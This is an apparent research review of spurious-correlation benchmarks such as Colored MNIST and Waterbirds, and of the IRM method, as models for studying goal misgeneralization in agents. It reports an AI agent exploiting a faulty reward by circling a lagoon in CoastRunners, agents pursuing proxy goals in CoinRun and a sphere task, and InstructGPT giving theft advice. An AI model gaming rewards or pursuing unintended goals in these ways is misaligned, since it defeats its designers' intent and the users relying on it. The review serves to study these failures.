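# Spurious-correlation benchmarks as models for experiments on goal misgeneralization

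## What are shortcuts and goal misgeneralization?

A spurious-correlation benchmark is a dataset for testing which properties of an input a trained classifier relies on. Its builders pick an irrelevant property, such as the colour of a handwritten digit (Colored MNIST) or the scenery behind a bird (Waterbirds), and arrange the training data so that this property predicts the correct answer. They then test the classifier on data where the property no longer predicts the answer, and a classifier that relied on it makes more mistakes. Goal misgeneralization is a similar failure in agents. An agent that earned its reward in training still acts skilfully in a new situation, but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. In the best-known case, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun to fetch a coin at the far end of each level kept running to the end after experimenters had moved the coin.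 Researchers who study such agents have reused the design of the benchmarks. Whether the benchmarks' findings also apply to agents depends on how much the two failures have in common.

### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a training procedure receives inputs together with the correct output for each, called a label: photographs, say, each marked "cow" or "no cow". The procedure searches a family of functions, usually all possible settings of the weights in a neural network, for a function f that makes small errors on average. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each error. If P is the distribution from which the examples come, the aim is a low value of

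R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P,

and the average loss over the training examples serves as an estimate of it. Since a network might simply memorize those examples, practitioners hold back a random part of the data as a test set. This test set comes from the same distribution as the training set; the technical term is i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. A good score on it supports a promise about average performance on further data from P. It is silent, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, stress, on how the classifier arrives at its answers.

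Suppose that in a collection of photographs, 95% of the pictures with a cow show grass and 95% of the pictures without a cow show no grass. The rule "answer cow if there is grass" is then right on 95% of the collection, and on about 95% of any test set drawn from it at random. A larger test set only measures this accuracy more precisely. If the correlation were perfect, the grass rule and a rule that recognizes cows by their shape would both score 100%. Their scores would differ only on data where the correlation is imperfect. If half the pictures of each kind show grass, for example, the grass rule falls to 50% while the shape rule stays at 100%. The cow's shape is the intended feature, the property that the designer wants the classifier to use. Grass is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but predicts it differently or not at all at test time.

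Real systems behave like this. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image-labelling service on photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for cows on a beach its top five labels included "water" and "beach" and not "cow". Because a few photographs are weak evidence, the paper also measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A classifier trained at ten locations misclassified 19% of animal images from those locations and 41% from nine new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. Scenery is therefore probably not the whole explanation, since lighting and camera angle also change with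 the location.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many failures of this kind under the term "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on i.i.d. test data but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set. In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once the experimenters broke the link between location and object. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The training data don't show that shape is the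 right rule, so the designer has to make that choice and supply it from outside the data.

When several rules fit the training data, the one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into its architecture, loss function and training method. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, so every pixel had its own weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have learned the location shortcut. A spurious correlation in the data therefore does not always lead to a shortcut. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five spurious correlations in a set of sound recordings, and the classifiers trained on them used four as shortcuts. Spurious correlations also mislead large vision-language models.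 *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) lists 124 that do, including one that leads models to judge that a person is wet because there is a lake nearby.

### When the data fit several rules

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a patient stays infectious. Early on, case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. For example, a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days and a β of 0.45 with a D of 4 days both give growth of 0.2 a day. Parameter pairs that fit the early data identically can predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on where it starts.

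The same thing happens in full-sized networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. Their mean accuracy on the ordinary test set was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large, and a copy's ordinary score poorly predicted its score on the pixelated images. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points when the brightness was changed, so the training data constrained some aspects of behaviour much more than others. All the copies did badly on pixelated images, averaging about 20%, and underspecification explains the differences between them but not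 this shared drop.

Some shared drops have what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural cause. In one set of photographs of skin lesions, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions that they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that the rest of the picture lacks. If so, the most accurate predictor on such data has to use the ink, and every well-trained copy will share the defect. A photograph of a cow, by contrast, usually shows enough of the animal to identify it without the grass, so a predictor that ignores grass can be as accurate as any other, but training does not strongly favour it. The remedy therefore depends on whether the training objective itself favours the wrong rule or the data only fail to exclude it.

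### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning has no labels. An agent acts in an environment, step by step, and receives a number that tells it how well things are going. The usual terms, as OpenAI's *Part 1* of an introductory course defines them, are these. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, and an observation is the part of it that the agent receives, for example the pixels of a game screen. The agent's policy is the rule, in practice often a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. After each action the environment produces a reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

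return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a coin worth 10 contributes about 6 to the return if the agent reaches it after 50 steps and less than 4 after 100. Training optimizes the policy for expected return.

In many experiments, a program generates a new level for each episode, such as a maze layout with its objects. Training on thousands of levels keeps the agent from memorizing one route, and researchers can measure its return on levels it wasn't trained on. But if the same generator produced those levels, the measurement has the same weakness as an i.i.d. test set, because two policies with different goals can earn the same return on every level the generator is likely to produce.

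### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of the failure. They say an agent trained on a reward R misgeneralizes its goal if, after some aspect of the environment changes, it gets little reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". Pursuing R is the intended goal, and pursuing the other reward is a proxy goal. They name two preconditions. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that survive the change, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it after the change. Neither guarantees the failure, because the goal the agent acquires again depends on inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues connect this to underspecification, since several ways of assigning reward to states fitted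 everything the agent experienced in their training levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the failure can occur even if some training levels distinguish the goals, as long as those levels are rare, because a policy that fails on a handful of levels loses almost no reward on average.

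*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated three-dimensional landscape, in an order that changed from episode to episode. It received a positive reward for each correct visit and a negative one for each mistake. During training, a partner often walked the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It still steered well around obstacles, but its score fell far below that of an agent moving at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had access to evidence that something was wrong.

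Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization applies to any learning system, including classifiers and language models. In the new situation, the model must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. They provisionally count a model as "capable" of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Behaviour is "consistent with" a goal if one can view it as performing that task well. The definition does not require the model to have desires or to represent a goal inside the network.

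The two definitions can disagree about an agent that runs past a coin because its network fails to register coins in unfamiliar places. The agent meets Langosco and colleagues' definition because it acts purposefully and earns little reward. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it counts only if brief tuning would get it to collect coins there; otherwise, it lacked a capability. Both definitions also leave a threshold unspecified. "A little tuning" has no fixed amount, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that Langosco and colleagues formalize goal-directedness but never specify what counts as low reward. Current usage follows what the two definitions share. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes goal misgeneralization simply as competent pursuit of unintended goals on unfamiliar inputs, and treats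 it as part of the broader question of how to predict from an agent's training which goals it will pursue elsewhere.

### Wrong rewards and plain incompetence

A badly chosen reward can also produce an agent that skilfully does the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports on an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the race. Geirhos and colleagues classed such exploited loopholes as shortcut learning, but the later literature separates the two. Langosco and colleagues distinguish an exploited loophole from a misgeneralized goal by the agent's score on the reward used in training, which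 is high for the boat and low for an agent with a misgeneralized goal. In the sphere experiment, the reward was correct throughout.

The test requires knowing what the feedback would have been, which is sometimes unclear. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that was tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless but gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the tuning had covered mostly innocent questions, the feedback was correct but failed to rule out the proxy goal "be informative". But the human raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, and if they would have preferred the harmful answer, the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur in one system.

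An agent can also fail to generalize because it is incompetent, in which case there is no goal to attribute to its behavior. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that stands still or wanders ends up with a reward of about 0 or 1, whereas the one that followed the wrong partner got a large negative reward. Reducing incompetence can make goal misgeneralization worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds and a learned model of what is rewarding. Improving the world model makes the agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, the agent uses that competence to pursue the wrong goal.

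Shah and colleagues think a classifier that relies on grass can be described as having a misgeneralized goal. They reinterpret several known cases this way, including a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, whose goal they describe as "detect snow". Langosco and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that in reinforcement learning, capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works and goals to the reward, but that supervised learning has no such clean division. Their caution seems right. The training data is ambiguous in the same way in both settings, but a classifier gives only a single answer, which doesn't show a skill separate from a goal the way an agent does when it crosses a maze to the wrong corner.

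The shared ambiguity can be shown in a table with four cells, one for each combination of values of the intended feature and the shortcut feature. Training examples usually fall in the two cells where the features agree, and there the intended rule and the shortcut give the same answer. The other two cells have few or no examples. Beery and colleagues' cows on the beach belong in one of them, and a green hillside without any animal belongs in the other. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network may label such a hillside "herd of grazing sheep".

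| | Spurious feature present (grass) | Spurious feature absent (no grass) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature present (cow) | Usually filled in training. Both rules answer "cow". | Rare or empty in training. The shape rule answers "cow", the grass rule "no cow". |
| Intended feature absent (no cow) | Rare or empty in training. The shape rule answers "no cow", the grass rule "cow". | Usually filled in training. Both rules answer "no cow". |

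For the agent among the spheres, the intended feature of a sphere is that it comes next in the order, and the spurious feature is that the partner is heading for it. Training covered one of the cells where these features disagree, because the partner sometimes dropped out partway through an episode. The agent then went on to the correct spheres from memory. But training never included a partner heading for a wrong sphere, and that gap was enough for the agent to fail when it met such a partner.

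## How do image and text benchmarks create a correlation and then break it?

The builder of a benchmark decides how many training and test examples go into each cell of such a table, and the most widely used benchmarks differ in these choices. In Colored MNIST, the shortcut is the best rule that can be learned from the training data. The shortcut in Waterbirds is worse than the intended rule even on the training data, so a classifier that adopts it has failed at its own training objective.

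### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made it into a task with two classes and two colours. They needed a test for the training method of the title, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in several training sets, so they built two training sets and one test set. Each image goes through four steps:

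1. The image gets a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. With a probability of 25%, this label flips. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
3. The image gets a colour code, which is a copy of the final label except that it flips with probability p.
4. Code 1 makes the digit red and code 0 makes it green.

The value of p is 0.2 in one training set, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test set. A handwritten 7, for example, has the preliminary label 1 and usually keeps it, so it is usually red in training and green at test.

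The digit is the intended feature and colour is the spurious one. A classifier that uses only colour, answering 1 for red and 0 for green, is right whenever the colour code was not flipped. It scores 80% and 90% on the two training sets (85% overall if they are equally large) and 10% on the test set. A classifier that uses only the digit is right whenever the label was not flipped, so it scores 75% on all three sets.

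One might expect a classifier that sees both features to do better than either rule. It can't, because the two kinds of flip are independent of each other, and the training images therefore fall into four types:

| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not match the label |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matches the label | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% | 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% |
| Digit does not match the label | 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% | 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% |

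When digit and colour point to the same answer, the classifier should give that answer. They point to different answers in 32.5% of the images. Colour is right in 21.25% of all images and the digit in 11.25%, so colour is right in about 65% of the disagreements. The best rule therefore follows colour on every image and scores 85%, the same as colour alone. This also holds within each training set. Even in the one with the weaker correlation, only colour is right in 20% of the images and only the digit is right in 15%. The digit still helps a network that outputs probabilities to lower its loss, because the label matches the colour in 94% of the images where the digit agrees with the colour and in only 65% where it disagrees. But the digit never changes which answer is more probable, so more training data of the same kind would only confirm the colour rule.

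Arjovsky and colleagues' results roughly matched the arithmetic. Standard training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets but 17.1% on the test set, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. With greyscale images, the same procedure reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test, close to the 75% ceiling, so the network could learn the digits from these noisy labels when colour was removed. Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, repeated the experiment and got test accuracies of 16.9% with colour and 72.7% in greyscale.

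No rule based on digit and colour can be expected to score above 85% on new data from the training distribution, so a network that reaches 87.4% in training has probably memorized some of the randomly flipped labels. At test, a pure colour rule would have scored 10%, but the network scored 17.1%. If the network always gave the label that digit and colour both indicated when they agreed, this score means that it followed the digit in about 11% of the images where they disagreed.

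Without the random flips in the second step, the digit would predict the label perfectly and colour would predict it only 85% of the time, so the best rule would be the intended one. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the intended feature fully informative if it contains all the information the input has about the label, and partially informative otherwise. In Colored MNIST, the digit is only partially informative, because colour depends on the final label and so carries information about the flips. They consider this the less usual case. Most human annotators look at the object and ignore its surroundings, which makes the object fully informative. An exception might be a blurred photograph where the annotators had to guess from the background.

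### Waterbirds

In Waterbirds, the intended feature, the bird itself, almost fully determines the label. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The photographs came from a collection that gives each bird's species and exact outline. Seabirds (such as albatrosses and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards) count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. In the validation and test sets, half of each group appears on water and half on land.

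The table gives group sizes from *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups without group labels. The last column gives the test error for each group after standard training, which Sagawa and colleagues reported in their slides.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 0.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 21% |
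| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 40% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 5% |

A classifier that uses only the background correctly labels 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) but only half of the test images. A classifier that recognizes the birds could in principle label every image in both sets correctly.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet, and it classified every training image correctly. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so it estimates accuracy on an i.i.d. test set, where 73% of the images would show landbirds on land. If every image in the balanced test set counts equally, the group errors in the table give an average of about 87%. Published averages for Waterbirds are comparable only if they use the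 same weights.

The error is about twice as high for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on water, and the training counts suggest a reason. Although 95% of each kind of bird was placed on the matching background, only 1.6% of the birds on land backgrounds are waterbirds, while 15% of the birds on water backgrounds are landbirds. A land background is therefore much stronger evidence for a landbird than a water background is for a waterbird.

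A network can classify all 56 waterbirds on land correctly in training and then fail on 40% of such birds at test, probably because it memorized many of the 56. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, showed how this can happen in a small artificial dataset. Each example had an intended feature, a spurious feature that was quicker to learn, and 1,200 random numbers unrelated to the label. A linear classifier used the spurious feature for the large groups and the random numbers to identify individual exceptions. It made no training errors, but what it had learned about the exceptions did not help it classify new examples.

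Preventing memorization is not enough to make a network learn the intended rule. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 7.1% on the training set and 6.7% on the test set, so the network behaved much like one that used only the background. Its average test accuracy was still 93.8%. A strong penalty on large weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 21.3% and an average accuracy of 95.7%.

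Standard training can also score well above 60%. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings, kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and reached 85.5% on the test set. The pretrained network also makes a difference. *$A^2$* (2026) reports results on full images for DINOv2, a family of image networks that learn from unlabelled pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 72.7% with a network of 21 million parameters and 92.8% with one of 1.1 billion. The larger network averaged 97.8%, so the background still lowers its worst-group accuracy by a few points, but Waterbirds no longer separates good image classifiers from bad ones as sharply as it did in 2019.

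### Hair colour and negation words

Sagawa and colleagues also used two datasets in which nobody had planted a correlation. One is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for many traits. The classifier has to say whether a person's hair is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. The counts in the training set are very uneven:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
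| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

In these portraits, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Standard training gave an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, or 74 of the 180 blond men in the test set. With so few images in that group, the standard error is almost 4 points. Sagawa and colleagues could not generate more pictures of blond men, so the test set has about the same mix as the training set, and the failure shows up only in the scores for separate groups.

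The other dataset, MultiNLI, consists of pairs of sentences. The classifier has to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment) or does neither (neutral). "The shop is open" and "The shop is closed", for instance, would be a contradiction. Crowd workers produced much of this material, and they apparently often used a negation to write a contradiction. The spurious feature is therefore whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Idrissi and colleagues counted the groups in the training set:

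| | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

Among pairs with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of pairs without one. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on these pairs. Its average accuracy was 82.5%, and its worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

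In both CelebA and MultiNLI, the spurious feature predicts the label poorly by itself. Most people in CelebA are not blond, even among women, so a classifier given only gender could do no better than always answer "not blond", which is right on 85% of the training images. Only 7% of the MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word, and the best rule based on these words alone scores 38%, compared with 33% for giving the same answer to every pair. The trained classifiers did much better than these rules, so they must have used other features too. The correlation seems to have changed their answers in particular cases, such as a man with fair hair, without fully replacing the intended feature. The worst-group accuracies on CelebA and Waterbirds are similarly low, but a classifier that follows scenery on nearly every image differs from one that usually relies on hair and gives too much weight to gender.

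### Two features that both fit perfectly

The spurious feature is the better predictor in Colored MNIST and the worse one in Waterbirds. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied the case in between, where two features fit the training data equally well. They stacked an MNIST digit on top of a small photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes. Every image in one class pairs a zero with a car, and every image in the other pairs a one with a truck. No training image pairs a zero with a truck or a one with a car, so the training set contains no evidence about which half should determine the label.

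To find out which half of the image a trained network used, they randomized one half at a time. They kept each photograph but replaced the digit above it with one from a randomly chosen image, and then did the reverse. The network depends on the randomized half if accuracy falls to 50%, and ignores it if accuracy doesn't change.

Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on the ordinary stacked images. Randomizing the digits scrambled their outputs across the two classes. Randomizing the photographs had practically no effect on their answers or on the distribution of the scores that determine those answers, so a network was just as confident when the photograph contradicted the digit. The photographs were learnable on their own, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell the cars from the trucks without any digits.

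That 95.4% means the digits were in practice a slightly better guide than the photographs, so the networks may have preferred them for that reason rather than for their simplicity. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues ruled this out with artificial data in which each input is a list of numbers and every number predicts the label perfectly. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary it requires. For the simple feature, one threshold separates the classes. For a complex feature, the classes alternate in five or seven bands along the number line, so a classifier needs several. The networks again used only the simple feature, even when the data contained one simple feature and 249 complex ones. After the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

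Shah, Tamuly and colleagues then made the simple feature less predictive. For 10% of the examples, it took a value near zero that gave no information about the class, so a classifier relying on it could score at most 95%, while each complex feature still allowed 100%. Fully connected networks scored about 95% on test data and fell to 50% when the researchers randomized the simple feature. Searching over learning rate, batch size and two other training settings did not help. Training therefore left these networks relying on the simple feature, even though a complex one would have allowed a higher score on data like their training data. The researchers conjecture that this result extends to real photographs.

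*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the stacked images to all ten classes. The label is the class of the photograph, so the photograph is the intended feature. Each digit always appears with the same class of photograph in training, but the pairing is random at test, so a classifier that uses only the digit falls from 100% accuracy to about 10%. The network in this experiment also relied mainly on the digits.

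### The choices behind a benchmark

The table compares the five benchmarks. Each percentage is the training accuracy of the best rule that uses only the given feature. The intended feature is listed at 100% on the assumption that the labels contain no errors.

| Benchmark | Spurious feature alone | Intended feature alone | Origin of the correlation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 85% | 75% | Planted | Correlation reversed |
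| Waterbirds | 95% | 100% | Planted | Decorrelated |
| CelebA | 85%, by always answering "not blond" | 100% | Found | Same mix as in training, scored by group |
| MultiNLI | 38% | 100% | Found | Same mix as in training, scored by group |
| Stacked images | 100% | 100% | Planted | One half randomized |

Benchmark builders can set a planted correlation to any strength, and small changes near 100% have large effects. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compares the usual 95% version of Waterbirds with a 100% version, whose training set has no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Standard fine-tuning of a pretrained network gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.9% on the 95% version and 18.7% on the 100% version. Benchmarks with the same name can also differ in correlation strength. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses versions of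 Colored MNIST in which colour matches the label in 80%, 90% or 95% of the training images. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses the same name for a task with five classes, five colours and a 99.5% match.

Whether the shortcut is the best rule depends on how well the spurious feature predicts the label compared with the intended one, not just on the strength of the correlation. If the spurious feature predicts better, as in Colored MNIST, the training objective favours the shortcut. This is the structural kind of failure that D'Amour and colleagues distinguish from underspecification, and even a learner with no bias towards simple features would show it. To do better, the learner needs information that the pooled training data lack, such as which of the two training sets each image came from. If the two features predict equally well, as in the stacked images,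 the training data favour neither, and the learner's inductive bias determines which it uses. The result on the stacked images therefore shows that networks are biased towards the simpler half, whereas a score of 17% on Colored MNIST is no evidence of a bias towards colour.

When the spurious feature predicts the label less well than the intended feature, relying on it is a failure even by the training objective, though the loss in accuracy can be tiny. *ExMap* uses a Colored MNIST without flipped labels, so the digit determines the label and colour matches it in 99% of the images. Standard training reached an average accuracy of 99.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 39.6%. A colour rule already scores 99%, so learning to read the digits could add only one more point. Simplicity may not be the only reason a network relies on the worse predictor. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023)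 separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and its "availability", meaning how easily a network picks it up. Deep networks relied on available features more than the statistically best classifier would, and availability could outweigh predictive power.

None of these comparisons determines which feature is intended. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) shows this with two versions of Colored MNIST whose pooled training sets are indistinguishable. In both, the digit matches the label in 75% of the pooled training images and colour matches it in 85%. At test, the digit keeps its relation to the label in the first version and colour matches in only 10% of cases, while in the second version colour keeps its relation and the digit drops to 10%. A classifier that always follows colour therefore scores 10% on the first version and 85% on the second.

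Planting a correlation lets the builder control how often each combination of label and spurious feature appears. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the Waterbirds test set because they could paste as many waterbirds onto forests as they needed. Correlations found in existing data are closer to the ones that cause trouble in practice, but some combinations may be missing and hard to add. Le and colleagues describe a collection of skin photographs in which hospital staff had applied a coloured patch next to almost half the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. To test a classifier on malignant lesions with a patch, someone would have to create the images.

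Image generators have made it easier to add missing combinations of feature and answer afterwards. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* started from errors that vision-language models had made on existing questions. A language model proposed a spurious feature that might explain each error, and human annotators checked the proposal. The researchers then generated ten images with the feature and ten without it for the same question. If the feature caused the error, accuracy should be higher on the images without it. However, a generated image may differ from a photograph in more than that one feature.

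The last choice is whether the test set removes the correlation or reverses it. If a two-class test set removes it, a classifier that relies only on the spurious feature scores 50%, the same as guessing, so a low score could mean either reliance on that feature or inability to do the task. Scores by group help to tell these apart, because a classifier that guesses does badly in every group, while one that follows the background does well in two of them. If the test set reverses the correlation, a classifier that relies on the shortcut scores below chance, which inability can't plausibly explain. But a classifier can then score well by using the spurious feature in the opposite direction. On the Colored MNIST test set, always answering the opposite of what the colour suggests would score 90%, compared with 75% for the digit rule. Le and colleagues met a mild form of this problem because their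 method selects training images that go against the original correlation, which could give it an unfair advantage on the reversed test set. They therefore varied the share of test images with mismatched colour from 10% to 90%. A standard network trained on their selection scored higher the more mismatched images the test set contained, so it was still using colour, but in the opposite direction. One trained on a carefully balanced selection scored about the same throughout.

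A cue-conflict test uses only images where the features point to different answers. The best-known examples combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Each answer counts toward the feature it matches, if any, and the result is the share of answers that followed each feature. An experimenter can compute this share without deciding which feature is correct.

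## What does a score on these benchmarks show?

A test score describes one trained classifier on one dataset, but researchers usually want to conclude more from it. Later work on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds found cases where it was wrong to conclude from a high score that a training method prevents shortcuts, and others where it was wrong to conclude from a low score that a network never learned the intended feature. Experiments on agents use the same design, so researchers who run them need to check for the same errors.

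### A high score from one method

The method proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, usually shortened to IRM, makes use of the split of the Colored MNIST training data into two sets. It treats a network as a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, followed by a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. It then looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible for every training set at once. If Rₑ is the average loss on training set e, the objective is to

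minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, provided that w minimizes Rₑ(·∘Φ) for every e.

Colour does not meet this condition. Red images have the label 1 about 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, so the best colour-based classifier for the first set is less confident than the best one for the second. The digit meets the condition because it matches the label 75% of the time in both sets.

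Checking the condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each training set every time Φ changes. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²] over Φ.

Here Φ is the whole network, w is a single number that multiplies its output, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The derivative is zero if scaling all outputs slightly up or down would not lower the loss on that training set. Suppose a network outputs log-odds and uses only colour. Its best output has a size of ln 4 ≈ 1.4 on the first training set and ln 9 ≈ 2.2 on the second, so no single size makes both derivatives zero. If the network uses only the digit, its best output has a size of ln 3 ≈ 1.1 on both sets, and at that size it incurs no penalty.

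IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy on the training sets and 66.9% on the reversed test set. Standard training scored 17.1% on the test set. A greyscale model, which had no access to colour, scored 73.0%, about six points above IRMv1.

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied the benchmark and got mostly encouraging results. IRMv1 beat standard training whenever the strength of the colour correlation differed between the training sets, and its lead grew with the difference. They also built a text version in which the final punctuation mark replaced colour. On this version, IRMv1 raised accuracy on data with the correlation reversed from 30.4% to 61.4%, about the same as that of a model trained without the planted marks.

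IRMv1 did less well in two other variations. With ten classes instead of two, its test accuracy fell from 67.6% to 58.6%, while a greyscale model stayed near 72%. Standard training reached only 39.2%. Choe and colleagues also removed the random label flips, so that the digit fully determined the label. Standard training then scored 92.7% and IRMv1 91.0%, although IRMv1 had trained for twenty times as many steps as usual. The greyscale model reached 97.9%, so colour still reduced accuracy, and IRMv1 did not prevent this.

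The version of Colored MNIST without label flips is a closer match for an agent experiment than the original. In the original, the shortcut is the best rule for the pooled training data. An agent trained with a correct reward never faces this problem, because the best policy for the intended goal gets at least as much reward in training as any policy that pursues a proxy goal.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that the penalty can fail even with unlimited data. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for colour. In their counterexample, the digit bit is wrong in 10% of cases everywhere. The colour bit is wrong in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training sets, and in 90% at test. The exact IRM objective then yields a predictor that uses only the digit, but the penalty version, with λ taken to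 infinity, yields one that relies on colour more than standard training does:

| Predictor | Squared loss at test |
|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.18 |
| Standard training | 0.28 |
| Penalty version of IRM | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 |

The penalty only tests whether scaling all outputs by the same factor would reduce the loss. The faulty predictor is overconfident when digit and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree. In this example, the two errors cancel at every strength of the colour correlation, so adding more training sets with similar correlations does not lead the method to the right predictor.

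The first three predictors in the table all follow the digit when the two bits disagree. They give the same yes-or-no answers and would all score 90% at test, so accuracy would not show that two of them rely on colour. An agent experiment that records only which object the agent reaches could miss a similar difference. Recording the policy's action probabilities is a simple safeguard.

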